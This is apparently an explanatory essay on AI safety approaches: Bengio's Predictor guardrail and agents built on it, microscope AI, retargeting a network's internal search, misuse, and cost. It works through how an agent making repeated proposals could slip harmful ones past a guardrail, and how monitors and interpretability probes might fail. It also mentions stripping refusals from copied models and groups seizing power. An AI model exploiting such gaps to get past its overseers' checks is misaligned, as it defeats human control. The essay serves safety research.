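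One precaution is to limit the number of attempts, for example by having a person take over after ten refusals. An agent that makes only harmful proposals would then have about a 1% chance of getting one approved before that. But if the Predictor also refuses one in 20 harmless proposals, an honest agent will reach the limit after about 200 proposals, and people will spend much of their time on false alarms.

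In his talk, Bengio agreed that engineers would have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail, and said he had plans for this. Lu and Bengio would supplement the Predictor with ordinary access controls, independent checks and a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so it can watch the agent without affecting it.

### Reading the model instead of running it

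Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, has suggested a way to learn from a model without relying on its answers. Evan Hubinger described the idea, called *microscope AI*, in a 2019 post about Olah's views. Researchers would train a model on data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. They would still have to run the model on examples to see how it works, but nobody would act on its outputs.

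A biologist who found an unknown regularity inside a model of proteins could test it in the laboratory, and it wouldn't matter much how the model had learned it. Even if Byrnes is right that new understanding has to be sought, people could in principle train a system that seeks it, then stop running the system and study what it learned, though they would still face any risks that arose during training. In a later survey of safety proposals, Hubinger added that researchers should use the tools they study the model with to check that it isn't itself optimising for something.

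In a small demonstration from chess in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, and picked positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and then did better on similar ones. However, they learned from examples, as they might from a stronger player's games, without anyone putting the concepts into words for them.

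By 2026, researchers could read individual facts from a model more easily than a theory. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. Some of that work used "quirky" models, which answer truthfully as one character and untruthfully as another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) explains that if the truthful character's knowledge were present only when that character was speaking, nobody could read it while the model was giving false answers. The probes' success suggests that the knowledge is often present at other times too, at least in models built for such experiments, where the researchers already knew the right answers.

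Newer tools give their findings in plain language. Researchers have trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, while *Split Personality Training* trains a second character within the same model to report what the model knows. But if these tools learn from questions that people can already answer, they may learn to say what a person would find plausible, as the human simulator does.

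A microscope would also have to show how the facts fit together. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to doing this for a small network that plays Sokoban, but they had to inspect it by hand and still couldn't interpret all of it. A large model of cancer would be far harder to interpret. According to Hubinger's post, Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as their concepts approached human ones, then harder again as their concepts moved beyond those. If so, the microscope would work worst on superhuman knowledge, which is what people would most want from it.

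### Giving the search a different target

In a 2022 post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed leaving the search in place. He suggested that people might align a capable system if they could "just retarget the search". They would find the part of the network that searches for plans, find where it stores its goal, and put a different goal there.

Aiming a network's search at what people want would work only if the network contains both a general search that takes its goal as an input and a concept close enough to what people want. The rhyming and Sokoban experiments come closest to showing such a search, since researchers could redirect a network by altering its internal plan. But each change affected one narrow kind of plan, and nobody has found a general search with its goal stored in a single place.

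Choosing the target raises the same problem as the vault. Suppose people want to protect a tree, and they point the search at the concept that becomes active when a person sees one. A plan to cut down the tree and replace it with a convincing papier-mâché copy would activate that concept just as well. The more plans the search can consider, the more likely it is to find one like this.

A mistake about what a model represents does more harm when retargeting a search than when using the model as a microscope. A biologist who misreads a model of proteins will probably run an experiment that fails, whereas a search with a slightly wrong target will look for cases where the target differs from what people want. A guardrail can at least be set to refuse in uncertain cases. But if Yudkowsky is right that hard problems require a general search, retargeting has an advantage, because it would use that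 search instead of trying to do without it.

### Building agents on the Predictor

Gwern expects people to turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, and LawZero now plans to do this itself. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the step after the guardrail would be an agent based on the same principles. An honest Predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and a program could use these estimates to choose actions.

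For example, suppose the program may not choose any action with more than a 0.5% chance of harm:

| Action | Chance of achieving the goal | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 0.1% |
| C | 30% | 0.01% |

It rejects A and chooses B. This is planning, and the whole system is an agent, but people can read the goal and the limit in the code and change either one.

Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could also give such an agent the same kind of guarantees, if engineers trained the Predictor in a modified way. The July paper doesn't cover such agents, so the claim still needs a published proof and a working system.

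A program that compares many plans will find the Predictor's rare mistakes, just as a persistent agent would, so the proof would have to account for them. If 1% of the plans are harmful and the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, about ten harmful plans will pass when the program compares a million. If it compares only 1,000, the chance that any harmful plan passes is about 1%, but the program is also less likely to find an excellent plan. Engineers could set this trade-off openly, which they can't do when the search is hidden inside a network, but competition would still push them to compare more plans.

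### Misuse

A system with no goals of its own also has no preference about what its users want. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument. The scaffold handles refusals, which makes the rules for them easy to inspect. But a thief who copied only the Predictor would get its knowledge of toxins without any of the refusals. Ordinary language models have a similar weakness, since people with a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing.

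Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks catastrophe is probably more likely to come from a small group using AI to seize power than from an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control. An honest Predictor wouldn't stop such a group and could help it plan. Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others.

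### Cost and timing

Vetting also takes computing power, since according to Bengio the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent. If each check takes as much computation as ten of the agent's actions, checking every action multiplies the total computation by eleven. Checking one action in 50 adds only 20%, but then the system needs a reliable way to identify the actions important enough to check.

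Bengio put the cost of training a Predictor at the scale of the leading models in the billions. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. The 300 million Canadian dollars that Canada and Germany committed in September is a large step, but it doesn't cover the full cost. Bengio argues that the method needn't cost more than current training, because it can reuse most of the same data and techniques, and that it might produce more capable systems.

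Wiblin was sceptical, and asked why AI companies weren't investing in the method if it would make their systems more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too absorbed in competing to try a different approach. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company could fall behind if it moved a fifth of its staff to the project and the project failed, while a company that was already losing might find the gamble attractive. Bengio thought this plausible, but neither named a company that might take the gamble.

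Companies already sell agents, and critics of LawZero worry that its system will arrive too late to matter. Adapting an existing language model would probably be quicker, but the safety theorem wouldn't cover the result. Bengio's most urgent request is that companies not design the next generation of AI using systems they can't trust. Wiblin thinks they will most likely do it anyway and feel reassured because the AI monitoring the work hasn't flagged anything.
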